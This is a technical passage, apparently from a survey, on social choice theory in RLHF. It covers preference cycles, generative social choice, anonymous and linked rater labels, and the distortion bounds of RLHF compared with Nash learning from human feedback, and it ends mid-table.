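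The probability of a cycle depends on how people's rankings vary. The simplest assumption, which social choice theorists call **impartial culture**, is that each rater independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. The probability rises only to about 8.8 per cent as the number of raters grows. Liu, Long and colleagues drew random proportions for the six possible rankings and found cycles in about 6 per cent of the draws.

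The number of responses has a much larger effect. Divide n responses into separate groups of three. Under impartial culture the groups are independent, so with three raters the probability that none contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. With 150 responses this is about 6 per cent, which leaves a probability of at least 94 per cent that a cycle exists somewhere. The true probability is higher, because this count ignores all the other triples. The theorem in the paper has the same form. With at least three raters, the probability of a cycle is at least

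1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the number of raters.

In the version of the paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, the growth is exponential and comes from the number of responses. Later papers summarise this result differently. Xiao and colleagues describe the growth as polynomial for three raters, and Dong and colleagues attribute it to a larger pool of raters.

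The paper's polynomial rate describes the probability that a Condorcet winner exists. With three raters and n responses, this probability falls as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. With more raters, the rate approaches 1/n. This result matters more for choosing a response, because a cycle among bad responses does no harm if some other response beats them all.

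Liu, Long and colleagues extend both results to the Luce model, in which some responses can be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must lie between two fixed positive bounds, and the constants in the cycle theorem now depend on these bounds and on the number of raters.

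This extension is weaker evidence against reward models than it may seem. In the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers one response to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the population's majorities follow the weights and contain no cycle. The cycles appear because a fixed, small panel of raters ranks more and more responses, many of which have nearly equal weights. If the responses are fixed and their weights all differ, the cycles disappear as more raters are added. Under impartial culture, every pair of responses is tied in the population. Both theorems are therefore better evidence about small panels than about whether the public's preferences are cyclic.

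Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often cycles occur in the large datasets used for RLHF. Liu, Long and colleagues cite a 2001 study as evidence that real preferences can be cyclic, but they don't estimate a rate for language model responses. Estimating one would require several raters for each of the three pairs in a triple of responses, but most datasets have one label per pair and often use each response only once.

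The number of alternatives also depends on the reward model, which must give the same score to any two responses with identical features. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses in a cycle, where each wins two thirds of its comparisons with the next. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the merged pair ties with the second, which hides both the cycle and the raters' preference between the two merged responses. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable training loss into the loss from merging responses and the loss from inconsistencies that no single score can reproduce. More detailed features reduce the first but can increase the second.

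They tested this on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. As the number of features increased, the loss from merging fell and the loss from inconsistency rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. But the loss from inconsistency doesn't count cycles, since it would be positive even for the colour example, which has none.

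### Majority rule in a space of features

Unlike random rankings, real judgments tend to be similar for similar responses. Political scientists have long studied such preferences using a spatial model, in which each option is a point, each voter has an ideal point, and voters prefer options closer to their ideal. If the options differ in only one respect, such as length, and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's ideal point beats every other option, however many there are.

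This result can fail with as few as two dimensions. Charles Plott published the condition for an unbeaten point in 1967. If the number of voters is odd and their ideal points all differ, the unbeaten point must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideals lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Moving one voter's ideal slightly can destroy this symmetry.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if every point loses to some other point in a majority vote, a chain of such votes can lead from any point to any other. Suppose responses differ in two features, and three raters have ideal points A = (0, 0), B = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10). Each response in the table defeats the one above it.

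| Response | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Who prefers it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 | |
| (7, 7) | 9.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 | B and C |
| (7, −6) | 9.2 | 6.7 | 17.5 | A and B |
| (15, 2) | 15.1 | 5.4 | 17.0 | B and C |
| (−14, 2) | 14.1 | 24.1 | 16.1 | A and C |

After four rounds, majority voting has led to a response that all three raters consider worse than the one they started with, and whoever chooses the order of the proposals can choose the outcome.

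Unlike this chain of votes, a single round of reward training scores all the sampled responses together, and the scores cannot form a cycle. McKelvey's theorem matters more for remedies that try to follow the majority. A response may beat every other one in the sample and still lose to one that the model didn't generate. Unless the raters' ideal points happen to satisfy Plott's condition, every response in the space loses to some other response, so a larger sample doesn't solve the problem.

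An infinite set may lack a best response even for one rater. If a rater always prefers a slightly longer answer and there is no length limit, every answer has a better one. A limit doesn't help if answers can approach it but never reach it. A numerical score is guaranteed to have a maximum if the score is continuous and the set is compact. Continuous means that the score doesn't jump between neighbouring points. In a space with finitely many features, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary. Real systems avoid this problem because a finite vocabulary and a length limit leave a finite, though enormous, set of texts. Continuity and compactness don't guarantee a majority winner. If we restrict the three raters above to a large closed square around their ideal points, every response in the square still loses to another one in it. A later section examines how probability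 distributions over responses can solve this problem.

### Generative social choice

Fish and colleagues take a more constructive approach. They let a language model write new alternatives on request, and they look for a small set of statements that represents different groups instead of a single winner. They call this **generative social choice**. It starts from people's opinions in their own words and produces a slate of k statements. The language model has to answer two kinds of query:

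- A **discriminative query** asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A **generative query** specifies a group of people and a number r, and asks for the statement with the highest possible r-th best rating in that group. The r people who like it most should all like it as much as possible.

With 100 people and five statements, the procedure first generates a statement using r = 20. It assigns this statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest, sets them aside, and repeats with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement.

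If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies **balanced justified representation**. This means that we can assign the n people to the slate's statements in equal groups (up to rounding) so that no coalition is neglected. A coalition is neglected if it contains at least n/k of the people and, for some rating level, all its members would rate the same possible statement at or above that level but rate their assigned statements below it.

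The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a coalition exists. When the procedure first set aside one of its members, the whole coalition was still available, so the generative query must have returned a statement that at least n/k people rate at or above that level. Everyone who received the statement in that round, including the coalition member, therefore rates it at least that highly, which contradicts the assumption.

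In the colour example, a slate of five would contain blue three times and red twice, so each voter would get their first choice. The generative query searches all possible statements, so unlike a vote on sampled responses, it can extend the guarantee to statements nobody has written.

A generative query about a whole country would not fit into a language model's input. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query is limited to even slightly fewer than n/k people, no procedure can guarantee representation, however many queries it makes. If each query is limited to an eighth of the population, a procedure can need exponentially many queries. Their examples rely on a huge number of statements that each appeal to one arbitrary set of people and nobody else. They consider this implausible for real opinions.

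If opinions have more structure, random samples of people are enough, and the sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population. Fish and colleagues measure this structure by the **VC dimension**, the size of the largest group in which, for every subset, some statement appeals to everyone in the subset and no one else in the group. For k statements, the required sample grows as k⁴ times the sum of this dimension and a logarithmic term. If opinions vary along three axes, the dimension is 4, and the formula for five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure gives about 12,000 people, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The result shows that the method can scale, but gives little assurance about a survey of 100 people.

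Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy, using GPT-4o and a sample of 100 US residents. Participants wrote about their views and rated five example statements on a seven-point scale. The model predicted ratings that the researchers had withheld, with an average error of 0.93 points. It correctly ordered 86.7 per cent of pairs with different ratings, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

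Generative queries were harder. The model could write a statement for a given group but had difficulty identifying which people might agree with each other, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find the groups. They then showed the final five statements to 100 new participants and matched each statement to a group of equal size. Eighty-four participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated theirs below "well".

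The original guarantee no longer holds if the model makes mistakes. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel to the first paper, proves a version that weakens gradually as the errors grow. A coalition may need to be larger, or have a stronger complaint, before this version protects it. The paper also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, statements of the first opinion must take up nine tenths of the available length.

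Boehmer and colleagues' implementation, PROSE, uses GPT-4o and needs only text from each person and a target length. They tested it on four datasets, drawn from drug reviews and an online deliberation about city improvements, and it did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

The new guarantee still depends on how close each generated statement comes to the best possible one. Researchers can check predicted ratings against real ones, but they can't check this closeness directly, because nobody knows which of all possible texts is best. If the language model consistently fails to generate some kinds of statement, that could still influence the outcome, and researchers would not detect it by comparing the method with others that use the same model.

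## What can be learned from a few comparisons by unidentified raters?

Each rater judges only a few of the responses that a model generates. A developer has to infer the raters' other preferences from these labels, often without knowing which labels came from the same person. People call such data anonymous, but they use the word to mean several different things.

### Equal voters, unlinked labels and sparse ballots

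In voting theory, **anonymity** is the axiom that the result must not change if two people swap ballots. It makes everyone count equally, and the Borda count and the Copeland rule both satisfy it. A secret ballot enforces anonymity while keeping each person's ballot whole.

**Unlinked labels** have no rater identifier, so nobody can reassemble each rater's ballot. The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules are unaffected because they use only pairwise win rates. Plurality voting, which counts first choices, needs whole ballots, and so does finding groups of like-minded raters. A pseudonym such as "rater 17" is enough to link a rater's labels.

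A ballot is **sparse** if its voter has compared only a tiny share of the pairs. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, and a rater may judge only one of them. Sparsity does not determine whether ballots are linked or voters are named, but the data for standard RLHF are usually both sparse and unlinked. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this anonymous pooling with recent calls to elicit preferences by group or individual.

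### What public datasets record

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced a dataset called Community Alignment and compared it with HH-RLHF and PRISM:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separates individual raters' labels | No | Yes | Yes |
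| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 raters, 2 countries | 2,215 raters, 5 countries |

The average HH-RLHF rater contributed nearly 1,500 comparisons, but the published data don't show which rater made each one. The standard loss gives a rater who made 1,000 comparisons a hundred times the weight of one who made ten, which can undermine equal treatment. If the data linked comparisons to raters, a developer could correct the imbalance by weighting each person equally.

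Even in Community Alignment the ballots are sparse. Raters chose the best of four responses, which shows their preference in only three of the six possible pairs, and most prompts have too few raters to measure disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that many open datasets have diverse raters who each judge a different set of responses. One dataset used in that paper had a single label for most comparisons, so the researchers kept only the small part with at least two labels. Practice is changing, though. HelpSteer2 first released only the average score from five raters, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that a later update added the individual annotations.

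When several people judge the same pair of responses, they agree about four times in five. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, has 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs, and its raters agreed on the better response 78.1 per cent of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, human raters agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 sampled comparisons.

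An agreement rate of 80 per cent is compatible with very different populations. If we ignore ties, raters could split about 89 to 11 on every pair, or they could be unanimous on 60 per cent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In either case, we still don't know whether the same people dissent each time. The disagreement may be noise if the dissenters change from pair to pair, but if they are always the same people, they may be a minority with different values.

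The raters may also differ from the people the model affects. A labelling platform hired the Community Alignment raters at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. For a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the same five countries, matched to each country's population on education and region as well as age and gender. A small pool can miss minority views entirely. Even if HH-RLHF's 115 raters had been a random sample of the public, there would be a 31 per cent chance that none of them held a view shared by one person in a hundred, and collecting more labels from the same raters would not lower that chance.

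### Winners from incomplete ballots

In 2005 Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang proposed analyzing elections with missing preferences by considering every way of completing the ballots. An alternative is a **possible winner** if it wins under at least one completion, and a **necessary winner** if it wins under all of them. If a necessary winner exists, the election can stop, because further answers from voters won't change the result.

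This approach gives useful answers when only a few preferences are missing. Suppose instead that ten responses compete, raters judge every pair equally often, and each rater judges just one pair. Any given response appears in a fifth of the labels, so at least four fifths of the raters have not ranked anything above it. Those raters could all rank it first, and the rest could rank it second. It would then win under the Borda count, the Copeland rule and plurality voting. Every response is therefore a possible winner and none is a necessary winner. Adding more raters would not help, because each would also judge only one pair.

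Another approach is to treat raters as random draws from a population and work out how many labels are needed to find a good winner with high probability. This number is called the **sample complexity**. For the Borda count it is manageable. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, shows that if each of the ten responses takes part in about 1,200 comparisons, we can be 95 per cent sure of choosing one whose average win rate is within 10 percentage points of the best. Each label counts for two responses, so this takes about 6,000 labels, and we don't need to know which ones came from the same rater. Majority rules can need far more labels when opinion is closely divided. For a single pair that splits the population 51 to 49, it takes about 6,800 labels to have a 95 per cent chance that the sample shows the right majority.

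These figures are for a single prompt, while most datasets have one comparison per prompt. Both approaches treat the alternatives as unrelated, so a developer can't use a label on one pair to infer anything about a new response or prompt. To learn from so few labels, the developer must assume that a person's judgments are somehow related.

### One comparison per person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that preferences are linear. Their model has four parts:

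- A response to a prompt is a vector φ of d features, such as a text embedding.
- Each voter has a type θ, a vector of length 1 that stays the same for all prompts. The voter's utility for a response is θ · φ, a weighted sum of its features.
- The electorate is an unknown probability distribution over types, and each rater is an independent draw from it.
- If two responses differ by the vector q, the voter prefers the first when θ · q is positive.

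They also assume that for any direction in the feature space, the developer can produce a prompt and two responses that differ in exactly that direction. The developer can then choose a direction q and, by asking for a comparison, learn whether the voter's type points towards or away from it.

Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. With two features, for example, q can be drawn at random from all compass directions. A voter whose type points east accepts every q with an eastward component. The northward and southward parts of the accepted directions cancel, so their average points east. If we count each rejected direction as zero, this average is 1/π, or about 0.32, times the voter's type. Averaging over many voters who each answer one question therefore gives about 0.32 times the average type. With more than two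 features, the factor is smaller but still known.

Because utilities are linear, a response's average utility over the population is the average type multiplied by φ. The developer therefore needs only the average type to score any response to any prompt, and doesn't have to learn any individual's preferences or link labels to raters.

The number of raters needed grows as (d/ε²) log(1/δ), where d is the number of features, ε is the permitted error in the average type, and δ is the probability of exceeding that error. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and an error of 0.1, d/ε² is about 410,000, before multiplying by the logarithm and an unspecified constant. This is more than twice the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF, though that many raters would cover all prompts at once.

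### Two comparisons from the same person

Populations with different tastes can give the same average answers. Suppose that in one population, half the people like long, formal answers and the other half like short, casual ones, while in another, every mixture of preferences about length and tone is equally common. If we ask each person one question, such as whether they prefer the longer of two equally formal answers, 50 per cent say yes in both populations. The same holds for tone, and for any other comparison, because for every voter there is another with opposite tastes. We therefore could not use unlinked labels to tell these populations apart, however many we collected.

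Now ask each person two questions, one about length and one about tone, and keep the answers together:

| Answers | Two camps | Even circle |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and more formal | 50% | 25% |
| Longer and more casual | 0% | 25% |
| Shorter and more formal | 0% | 25% |
| Shorter and more casual | 50% | 25% |

Half of the divided population chooses both the longer and the more formal answer, compared with a quarter of the circle. This difference depends on the two camps lying at 45 degrees to each question direction. If one camp cared only about length and the other wanted the opposite, with slight random variation in tone, the same questions would give 25 per cent in all four rows. Drawing the question directions at random avoids depending on a lucky choice.

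The difference matters to anyone who cares about inequality. In both populations the average type is zero, so every response has an average utility of zero and the welfare criterion ranks them all equally. In the population with two camps, a long, formal answer (a vector of length 1 in that direction) gives one camp a utility of +1 and the other −1, while a long, casual answer gives everyone 0. Ge and colleagues consider a criterion that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from average utility. For the two camps, this criterion ranks the long, casual answer higher. For the circle, it ranks the two answers equally, because both have a standard deviation of about 0.71.

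A developer who can offer two responses would also benefit from knowing whether the population is the two camps or the circle. If each person can pick the response they prefer, offering a long, formal answer and a short, casual one gives an average utility of 1 for the two camps but only about 0.64 for the circle.

Ge and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The second moment of the distribution, the table of average products of each pair of coordinates of θ, determines how widely utilities vary. Two linked comparisons per person identify it, but one does not. To estimate it, Ge and colleagues draw both directions at random, multiply them together when the voter accepts both, and average the results. For a single voter, this average is the product of θ with itself, times a known constant.

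Two comparisons known to come from the same person identify the entire distribution of types. The proof uses the fact that single comparisons already determine the average of every polynomial in θ whose terms all have odd degree. A term of even degree is a product of two odd ones, so one of a person's answers provides the first factor and their other answer provides the second. Both answers must come from the same person because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

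Identifying a distribution in principle is much easier than estimating it. The number of people needed to estimate the second moment grows in proportion to d, the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor. For the fourth moment, the bound on the number of people grows as d² if each person answers four questions, but as (d + 1)^14 if each answers two. With ten features, these factors are 100 and about 380 trillion. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer people, but nobody should expect to recover the full distribution over thousands of features from two answers per person.

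A stronger question can replace the second one. If voters report only whether they strongly prefer the first response, meaning that θ · q exceeds a fixed threshold, one answer per person identifies the whole distribution for almost every threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 0.8, half of the divided population strongly prefers a long, formal answer to a short, casual one, compared with about 20 per cent of the circle. The method requires everyone to mean the same thing by "strongly". Ge and colleagues do not establish how many people it would need.

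The results also hold when voters answer at random with probabilities that depend on θ · q, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but noise makes the two populations harder to tell apart. Without noise, each person's two answers always match in the divided population (longer with more formal, or shorter with more casual) and match half the time in the circle, so five people would usually be enough to tell which population they came from. With Bradley-Terry noise and question vectors of length 1, the answers match 56 per cent of the time in the divided population and 50 per cent in the circle. Telling these apart with a 5 per cent chance of error either way takes about 800 people.

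The assumption that every comparison direction is available is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. When they drew four responses independently, on average across models only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional response and 30 per cent contained a survival response. When such responses are missing, we can learn little about who would prefer them, even from perfectly linked labels. Asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

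Deliberately varying the responses also affected training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models towards each of the four values, using GPT-4o both as the rater and as the judge of the results. With independently sampled responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as chance. With deliberately varied responses, they won 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that developers can widen the range of directions they ask about, though the wider range still falls far short of covering every direction.

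### Raters without a common scale

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about averages. It divides people into types, each with its own reward function, and assumes that people of each type choose according to a model such as Bradley-Terry. It proves that no method can learn from unlinked labels how options rank by average reward, which extends earlier results by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Procaccia and colleagues.

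Two populations can produce labels that look the same even though a different response is better in each. In one population, everyone gives response A a lead of 0.34 over B, so A wins 58.5 per cent of comparisons. In the other, 80 per cent of people give A a lead of 1 and the rest give B a lead of 6. A again wins 58.5 per cent, but B has the higher average reward, by 0.4.

The two papers make different assumptions about how strongly people can feel. Ge and colleagues give every voter's type the same length, so nobody can care six times as much as someone else about everything. Without that restriction, a voter who answers consistently would give the same answers whether their type had length 1 or length 6. The theorem about one comparison per person therefore assumes that everyone's preferences have equal overall strength, which is a value judgment as well as a mathematical assumption. Under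 it, the low-income students in the college assistant example can care more about the grant than about other things, but they can't have more at stake overall than other students.

Linked labels help in this setting too. If each person compares A and B twice, with independent noise, 34 per cent choose A both times in the uniform population and 43 per cent do in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues use such joint answers to estimate how much the lead varies between people, and then add a correction to direct preference optimisation. They also prove that no method in a broad class, which covers most practical training, can estimate this variation consistently from unlinked labels. The correction is approximate because it comes from expanding the Bradley-Terry curve around the average lead. It should work worst when leads differ widely, as they do here.

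An exact answer is possible if one person of every type labels each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses A, given that they are unanimous, depend only on the sum of A's reward leads over B across the types. For example, let one type give A a lead of 3 and two others each give B a lead of 1. Most types prefer B, but A has the higher average reward. All three choose A in 6.9 per cent of cases and B in 2.5 per cent, so the unanimous labels correctly favour A. The types disagree in the other 91 per cent of cases, which are not used. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every case in which the types disagree.

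An experiment on HH-RLHF tested this with three types of simulated rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on unlinked labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9 per cent. To get a unanimous label for every pair, the researchers repeated the simulated vote until all three types agreed. Doing this with real raters would be expensive. The experiment shows that unlinked labels can work fairly well in a favourable case, although they have no guarantee.

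How much average utility such methods can lose in the worst case is the subject of the next section.

### What linked labels cost

Keeping a pseudonym next to each label costs almost nothing when raters already judge many pairs, but having several people judge the same pair costs money. Ten labels on each of Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts come to 25,820 labels, enough to cover ten times as many prompts with one label each. Ge and colleagues' method avoids this expense because it needs two answers from each person but never has two people answer the same question.

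Shirali and colleagues note that a separate reward model for each type of rater would use all the labels, including the disagreements, but would require more training and storage. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a less demanding version, which learns a small set of shared reward functions and represents each rater by a set of weights on them. Freedman cites earlier work in which about ten comparisons were enough to fit a new person's weights, fewer than the median rater supplied in PRISM or Community Alignment. Each rater's model can then rank any list of responses, so its predictions can replace the missing ballots. The resulting votes are only as good as those predictions, and Freedman's own demonstration used simulated raters.

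A developer must also decide which differences between raters to model. Liu and colleagues describe a common approach in which all raters share one reward function and differ only in a reliability parameter. This works when some raters are careless, but if two groups hold opposite views, the model can account for the disagreement only by treating one group as unreliable.

A single label poses little privacy risk, but dozens of linked answers about religion, politics or grief can amount to a profile of the rater. Removing names may not protect the rater. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a Netflix subscriber's film ratings, with approximate dates, could usually find that person's record in a supposedly anonymous dataset. Demographic details and written explanations make such matching easier.

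A developer can estimate the second moment by storing two answers per record with no lasting identifier. The estimate is an average over people, so the developer could add each person's contribution to a running total and delete the answers. The developer could not then build personal reward models later or run any error check that requires the original labels.

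## How far can the trained model fall short of the best average outcome?

A win rate measures how often people choose a response, not how strongly they prefer it. A win rate of 60 per cent for response A over response B may mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 60 per cent of people firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B. A has the higher average utility in the first case, and also in the second if both groups' preferences are equally strong. But if 60 per cent of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1, A's average utility is 0.006 and B's is 0.4. A developer who follows the majority then gets less than a sixtieth of the average utility that B would give.

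**Distortion** measures this kind of loss. It is the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule delivers, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the votes. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility. A distortion of 3 means that people could end up with a third of the average utility they might have had, as in an example from the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021). Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the concept in 2006.

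### The classical bounds

If utilities have no limit, one voter might care about B a million times more than everyone else cares about anything, and no deterministic rule can guard against this. Theorists therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Under that assumption, choosing A in the 60–40 vote is worst when A's supporters are almost indifferent, valuing each option at about 0.5, while B's supporters value only B. B's average utility is then about 0.7 and A's is about 0.3, so the distortion is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

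A rule can lower the distortion by picking the winner at random. If it chooses A with probability 57 per cent and B otherwise, the distortion falls to 1.48. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) describes how to compute the best probabilities for any set of rankings. In its example with three alternatives, the best probabilities are about 59, 41 and 0 per cent, and the distortion is about 1.54.

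Hedging works less well as the number of alternatives grows. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and the voters form ten equal groups, each with a different favourite. Any rule must give at least one of the ten favourites a probability of no more than 10 per cent. In the worst case, the group that prefers that favourite gives it a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while all the other voters value the 100 alternatives equally, at 0.01 each. That favourite then has an average utility of 0.109, but the rule's expected average utility is at most 0.019, so the distortion is about 5.7. With 10,000 alternatives and 100 groups, the same construction gives a distortion of about 51. In general, the distortion of even the best randomised rule grows as √m, where m is the number of alternatives.

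The lowest distortion that a deterministic rule can guarantee grows as m². Plurality voting achieves this rate, because at least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first and each of them values it at 1/m or more. The Borda count and every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion, because they can select a compromise that no voter ranks first and that every voter might value at zero.

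These bounds say almost nothing about language models. With the 10^300 possible texts of an earlier section, √m is 10^150.

### Why noisy answers help

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, found that the number of alternatives drops out of the bound if people answer with some randomness. In their model, each person has their own utilities u between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability

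σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

Each person therefore follows their own Bradley-Terry model, whereas standard RLHF fits one model to everybody's labels. The parameter β sets how reliably people choose the response they prefer. If β = 4.6, someone comparing an ideal response with a worthless one picks the ideal one 99 per cent of the time. They pick the better response 91 per cent of the time if the utilities differ by 0.5, and 61 per cent if they differ by 0.1.

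People who hardly care make more mistakes, so the win rates now carry some information about intensity. In the population above, where 60 per cent value A at 0.01, setting β = 4.6 means that these people choose almost at random, while B's supporters choose B 99 per cent of the time. A wins only 31 per cent of the comparisons, so the result correctly favours B. The classical model treats every vote as an exact report, and this departure from it helps the developer.

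If the probability of choosing a response rose in a straight line with its utility, we could calculate average utilities exactly from the win rates. But the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the utility gap grows. With β = 4.6, a gap of 0.01 moves the probability about 1.15 percentage points away from one half. At that rate, a gap of 1 would move it by 115 points, but the actual change is only 49. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should, by a factor of up to 115/49, or about 2.3.

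Gölz and colleagues turn this factor into a limit on every method. Suppose 2.3 per cent of people value a response *a* at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value *a* at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With β = 4.6, the two groups exactly balance, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. If each person answers one question, the labels are indistinguishable from coin flips, and no quantity of them can show which response is special. Yet the average utility of *a* is 0.023, against just under 0.01 for the others. When there are many responses, a method can do little better than guess, and its distortion approaches

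(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is 2.34 for β = 4.6 and close to β/2 for large β.

A method that links several answers from each person might identify *a*. But the same bound holds for any method that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other response in a head-to-head majority vote) no more than an equal 1/m share of the probability. Both RLHF and the alternative below meet this condition.

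### Two training methods compared

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains towards a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion never exceeds the formula above, so no method can offer a better worst-case guarantee from one comparison per person.

The proof is short. Let V be the average utility of NLHF's policy and W that of the best permitted policy. NLHF's policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted policy, including the best one. The steepest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is β/4, and its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is σ(β) − 1/2. Crediting V with the steep slope and W with the shallow one can only overstate NLHF's win rate, so

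0 ≤ (β/4)V − (σ(β) − 1/2)W.

Rearranging gives a bound on W/V, which is the formula above.

RLHF follows the Borda count, so deriving the upper bound requires comparing the Borda winner with the average sampled response, and then comparing that average with the best response. Each step can lose the same factor, so the upper bound contains that factor squared. The table gives values for the paper's bounds, assuming that the policy can move any distance from the reference policy and that the developer samples both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution.

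| How often people pick an ideal response over a worthless one | β | NLHF's distortion | RLHF's is at least | RLHF's is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 | 11.97 |

As β grows, the lower bound for RLHF approaches β, twice the figure for NLHF. More reliable raters make the guarantees worse, because people who never make mistakes reveal only which response they prefer, not how strongly. The majority labels discussed earlier have a similar drawback, since they leave out the size of the majority and therefore the information about intensity that the win rate contained.

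RLHF's extra loss comes from the opponents that the sampling supplies. Suppose β = 4.6 and people value three responses as follows:

| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |

Response a wins half of its comparisons against b, and c wins very slightly more than half. If b makes up 99 per cent of the samples, these comparisons determine the Borda ranking, and c comes first. Yet a has about 3.1 times the average utility of c. Response a also wins 50.7 per cent of its direct comparisons with c, but these are too rare to change the ranking.

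### When the policy must stay near the reference policy

Real training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, and show that the two versions are equivalent for a suitable choice of limit. NLHF keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy within the limit, but RLHF's distortion can now grow exponentially in β. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, because it is equivalent to RLHF in this model.

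The construction again uses three responses. With β = 4.6, the utilities are:

| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 9% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most people think c is best and slightly prefer a to b. Almost all of the labels compare a or b with c. Option b wins 10 per cent of its comparisons with c because a minority strongly prefers b, while a wins only 7 per cent. The reward model therefore scores b above a, even though a wins 66 per cent of their direct comparisons.

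This error would be harmless if the policy could move to c. But suppose the reference policy gives c a probability of one in a billion and divides the rest equally between a and b. Moving all the probability to a, or all of it to b, gives a KL divergence of about log 2, or 0.69, while moving it all to c gives 20.7. With a limit of log 2, the policy must keep most of its probability on a and b, and training with the reward model moves that probability to b.

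At β = 4.6, a has only about twice the average utility of b. If β doubles to 9.2, people choose an ideal response over a worthless one 9,999 times in 10,000. A minority of about 0.1 per cent is then enough to put b ahead, even though a has about 109 times the average utility of b.

The example depends on a mismatch between the responses raters compared and those the reference policy produces. Such a mismatch could arise when a developer reuses preference data about another model's responses. However, the proof requires an extreme mismatch. For β = 4.6, it sets the reference probability of c below 10^−86, so it doesn't show how far the trained model would fall short under a milder mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs if the compared responses come from the reference policy.

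### When the two responses in a pair are related

RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for any β if the developer doesn't sample the two responses in a pair independently. This failure requires no limit on the policy's movement. The construction has three equal groups of people and a sequence of responses, each of which takes all the utility from the group that liked the previous response most, and gives each of the other groups less than half of that amount. With β = 4.6 the sequence begins:

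| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
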